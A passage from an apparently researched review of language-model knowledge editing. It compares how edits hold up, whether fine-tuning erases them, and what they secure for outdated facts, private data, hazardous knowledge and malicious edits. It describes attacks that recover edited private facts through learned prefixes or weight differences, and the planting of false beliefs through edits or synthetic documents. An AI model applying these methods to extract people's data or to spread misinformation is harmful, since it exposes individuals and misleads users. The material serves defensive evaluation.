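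To decide what to change in the embeddings, EMBER uses a sparse matrix factorisation, which breaks a matrix into simpler parts. As controls, the comparison included adding noise to the same embeddings and replacing them with an average. Both worked substantially less well, so the gain doesn't come merely from damaging the embeddings. The gain persisted in open-ended answers but was smaller.

Text placed before the name "Curie" can weaken an MLP edit but not an embedding edit, because the model looks up the name's embedding before it processes any context. Such text can still help the model find the original fact through other components, so a learned prefix would be worth trying on EMBER too. EMBER was not among Baser and colleagues' five editing methods.

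The same property limits which prompts the edit affects. A prompt that describes Curie without naming her doesn't use the edited embedding. Neither does one that splits her name into unusual tokens, unless the edit covers those tokens too. The edit also applies to every other use of the token, including Pierre Curie and the curie as a unit of radioactivity. In GPT-2, the embedding matrix also serves as the output layer, so changing a token's embedding could alter how likely the model is to write that word. An auditor should therefore test other people and things that share the token, as well as prompts that refer to Marie Curie without using it.

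## What an edit can and cannot secure

Whether it matters that the original answer can be recovered depends on who might look for it and what they can do with the model. Most users only ask ordinary questions, but someone more determined might send thousands of queries, download the weights, or train the model further. Each kind of access adds to the ones before it, so an edit that is good enough for ordinary questions may be useless against further training.

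| Use of the edit | Who might seek the original fact | Likely access | Tests that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating an outdated fact | Usually nobody, though users may come across it | Ordinary questions | Rewordings, added context, challenges and multi-hop questions |
| Removing private data | Someone looking for a particular person's details | Many queries, and the weights if they are public | Several guesses per fact and trained text prompts; for public weights, also learned prefixes and reversal |
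| Removing hazardous knowledge | A determined person or group | Everything up to further training | Retraining on related material, then testing on held-out facts |
| Undoing a malicious edit | The model's owner, or a user who wants the true answer | The edited weights, often without the old ones | Reversal without knowing the original answer |

### Updating an outdated fact

When a country elects a new president, an edit to the model doesn't need to hide the old president's name. The model should keep it, since users may ask who held the office before. The edit works if the model gives the new answer in normal use, so a learned prefix that brings back the old answer doesn't count against it. Ma and colleagues found a more serious problem, which is that the old answer can also return when a biography comes before the question, and users do paste in such text.

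In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well new facts hold in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 24 false facts, one at a time, using three methods: AlphaEdit, a persuasive system prompt, and fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with the false fact, such as news articles and textbook passages, and they trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

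Some tests checked whether the model used the new fact in related work. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven. Other tests challenged the new fact. In one, the prompt included a warning that the model's recent training had contained something false. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns.

AlphaEdit did poorly both when the model had to use the false fact in related tasks and when the fact was challenged. When the false fact was given in the system prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often stopped asserting it when challenged. Training on synthetic documents did well on both kinds of test, except for facts that contradict basic knowledge. For example, after this training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems but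 could still identify it as false in a text.

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because each fact was a story several paragraphs long, which Slocum and colleagues had to break into single sentences that AlphaEdit could handle. A simpler edit, such as "Marie Curie discovered krypton", might hold better. Their results are good evidence that editing is a poor way to add a connected set of facts, but weaker evidence about single triples.

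They also didn't try to recover the original facts. After a model was trained on synthetic documents, probes trained to separate true statements from false ones usually classified the original fact as false. But the statement given to the model already contained the original fact, so this doesn't show whether the model could still produce it unaided.

Synthetic documents cost more than an edit. Writing them took about 20 million tokens and $80 per fact, and the model trained on them sometimes brought up the new fact where it had little relevance. They may still be worth it for a few important facts. For a new president's name, an edit that usually makes the model give the new name instead of the old one may be enough, as long as the number of edits stays small. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that most methods preserved a model's general abilities for no more than a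 few dozen edits, and that the edited models also became less safe. A developer should measure this damage for the method and number of edits they plan to use.

### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after editing it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models of up to 8 billion parameters and then trained them on tasks unrelated to the edits. The table shows scores for giving the new answer after 1,000 zsRE edits, before and after training on commonsense questions. LoRA trains small matrices that add to the existing weights, while full fine-tuning can change every weight.

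| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama2 (7B), AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of the AlphaEdit edits in the other two models. Because the results vary so much, a developer can't predict from one model whether edits will persist in another, and should repeat the tests after the last round of training.

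A model that loses the new answer doesn't always return to the original. In one example, an edit changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". In another, an edit changed "India" to "Poland", and fine-tuning brought back "India". Cheng and colleagues don't report how often each happens.

Their CounterFact scores offer an indirect estimate, since these compare the new answer with the original. In one experiment, they made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2 and then trained only the edited layers. The score fell from 100% to 57.8%, so the original answer was then at least as likely as the new one in about 42% of cases. As with Xie and colleagues' OP, the model may have given neither answer.

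Training only the layers that the edit had left unchanged still lowered the score to 60.3%. So the original answer can again become more likely than the new one without any change to the edited weights. The other layers may start to support the original answer more, or they may stop passing on the signal for the new one.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training a few layers removes more edits than training all of them. In this experiment, training all the layers left the score at 90.6%. But in their main results they report 52.4% for ordinary LoRA training with the same model, dataset, editing method and number of edits, so the effect of choosing particular layers is uncertain.

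If a model loses a routine update, the developer has to make the edit again. The risk is greater with private data, because a company that fine-tunes the model for customer service could unintentionally make someone's old address more likely to appear.

### Removing private data

Suppose a developer uses MEMIT to edit 200 private facts, such as phone numbers, and offers the model only as a text service. The text version of Baser and colleagues' prefix recovered 49.0% of edited facts on average. At that rate, one such sequence of tokens would recover

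0.49 × 200 = 98 facts

If each recovery were independent, the total would usually fall between 84 and 112. That range accounts only for chance variation and assumes that the 49% rate is right for this model and these facts. There are good reasons to doubt that it is right for either.

The rate is an average over GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama3-8B-Instruct. Finding the tokens requires a model's weights and the original answers to some edited facts, which an outsider may not have for a commercial service. A token sequence found on one model may not work on another. Model size could also matter, and none of the reversal and recovery experiments described earlier used a model with more than 14 billion parameters. A larger model may have memorised more private facts and have more ways to reach them, but an edit might also work differently in it. Slocum and colleagues ran tests at 70 billion parameters,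 but they measured how well new facts hold, not whether the original ones can be recovered.

Phone numbers also differ from CounterFact facts. A prefix can lead a model to guess "French" as someone's native language, but it can't lead it to guess a phone number. Moreover, the recovery score checks only one token. If a phone number takes four tokens and the model has an independent 49% chance of getting each one right, it will produce the whole number

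0.49⁴ ≈ 5.8%

of the time, or for about 12 of the 200 people. In practice, the first few digits may be enough for the model to recall the rest, which would bring the total closer to 98. The model must also have memorised the number in the first place, which the score doesn't test.

The rate may also be higher than 49%, because that figure comes from one sequence and one answer per fact. An attacker can try many sequences and collect several guesses, as Patil and colleagues allowed in their attacks.

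Even a far lower rate might be unacceptable. At 1%, the developer should expect two of the 200 facts to leak, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. For an even chance of no leak, the rate would have to be about 0.35%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the developer would have to test more than 850 facts of the same kind and recover none.

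An edit can make accidental disclosure less likely, but a developer who promises that the data is gone needs much stronger evidence than the usual scores. If the weights are public, the developer should also expect attacks that use learned prefixes and changes to the edited matrices. These attacks have recovered well over half of the original outputs in many of the models tested.

### What the weight change reveals

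Publishing an edited model creates another problem if people still have the old version. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that the difference between the two sets of weights can reveal whose facts the developer changed. This difference contains information about the edited subject's key, as the edit formula implies, and an attacker can check candidate names against it.

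With batches of 100 edits, this method identified 94% to 99% of the edited subjects. An edited model becomes unusually confident on the prompts used to edit it, so Sun and colleagues then used that confidence to search for those prompts. After 100 MEMIT edits, their top 20 guesses included the original answer for 74% to 81% of CounterFact facts and 42% to 65% of zsRE facts.

These figures depend on candidate lists that include the right name and the right prompt. For an obscure person, such a list may be hard to make. The original answers also came from the old model, so they aren't evidence that the edited model kept them. But anyone with the old model could already ask it for a phone number, and they can learn from the edit whose number to ask for. In some cases, the fact that a person asked for removal is itself sensitive.

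Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that mixes traces of unrelated subjects into the weight change. They tested it with 100 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. Without the defence, the edited subjects had an average rank of about 51 on the list of candidates, close to the 50.5 that a perfect attack would give. With the defence at a moderate strength, the average rank was 394 for MEMIT, and 96% of the edits still worked. At a higher strength, AlphaEdit's edit success rate fell to 46%.

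The defence hides the subjects, but the old version still contains the data. Once people have downloaded that version, the developer can't take it back or change what it contains by editing a later release.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Someone who wants to misuse a model may be willing to retrain it, so tests that only change the prompt are too weak here. Hazardous knowledge is also rarely a single triple. A dangerous procedure depends on many related facts, and a model that has lost one might infer the missing fact from the others.

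An alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data before training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They tested the models on a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats.

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The strictest version discarded all of these, 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version ran some of them through a classifier to determine which to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and models trained on the filtered data did about as well on general benchmarks as those trained without filtering.

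O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still had little of the knowledge after 10,000 training steps. In earlier work, several hundred steps were usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers also compared filtering with other safeguards, including *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal vectors when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text weakened circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

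A likely reason is that, after filtering, fine-tuning has to teach the model a fact it never learned, whereas a little training may be enough to make a fact it still holds accessible again. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test ROME or MEMIT, so the comparison with editing is indirect. But Deeb and Roger found that retraining often restores facts after unlearning, and there is no clear reason to expect an edit to a few MLP layers to resist retraining better.

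Filtered models could still use the answer when the prompt included a passage containing it, much as a model with a search tool could. Adding circuit breaking reduced this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for someone who already has the equipment. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

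They also tried adding false biology documents to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents, each written separately, did not form a coherent false account. Slocum and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because making their documents more consistent with one another strengthened the false facts considerably.

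The biggest practical drawback of filtering training data is that a developer has to know what to filter before training begins. Filtering can't remove anything from a model that already exists. It is a good choice for whole subjects that the developer can name in advance, but of little use when someone later asks to have a phone number removed. For hazardous knowledge in an existing model, an edit may be one layer of protection, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it if others can train the model.

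### Undoing a malicious edit

For this last use, it helps if the original fact survives. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that editing methods attract anyone who wants a model to spread misinformation, because they need little compute, are widely available and are hard to notice. People can also upload altered models to public sites, where others download them without any check. If the edit had erased the true answer, the owner of such a model would need another source for it.

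The simplest remedy is to restore a trusted copy of the old weights. Reversing the edit is useful when no such copy exists, or when restoring it would also undo legitimate changes. Deleting the components with the largest singular values suits these cases because it requires no information about what the attacker changed, though it works less well on AlphaEdit edits.

A defender may also want to know what the attacker planted. In their work on reversal, Youssef and colleagues built EditScope, a method for reading the new answer from the edited weights. They made 600 edits to a model and saved the edited matrix from each. They then put each matrix into the model in turn, gave it the same five meaningless tokens as input, and trained one layer to output the new answer. Since the input never changed, the model could get the answer only from the matrix.

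EditScope identified the new answer in 91% to 99% of ROME edits it had not seen, depending on the model. For relations absent from its training data, the range was 87% to nearly 100%. Given the Marie Curie edit, it would ideally output "krypton", which greatly narrows the search for the altered fact but doesn't identify Curie or restore radium. To make suitable training examples, the defender has to guess which editing method the attacker used. The main experiments covered only models with a single edit.

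Fine-tuning is a less dependable remedy. In the Llama2 experiment above, training only the edited layers left more than half of the new answers ahead of the originals. The model also averaged only 65% on the training tasks, compared with 81% when all layers were trained. Even when fine-tuning removes an edit, the model can give a third answer, so the defender would still have to check that it gives the true one again.

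An attacker can also train the model on synthetic documents instead of editing it, as Slocum and colleagues did. The reversal methods described earlier all target edits to MLP weights, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether a defender could undo such training.
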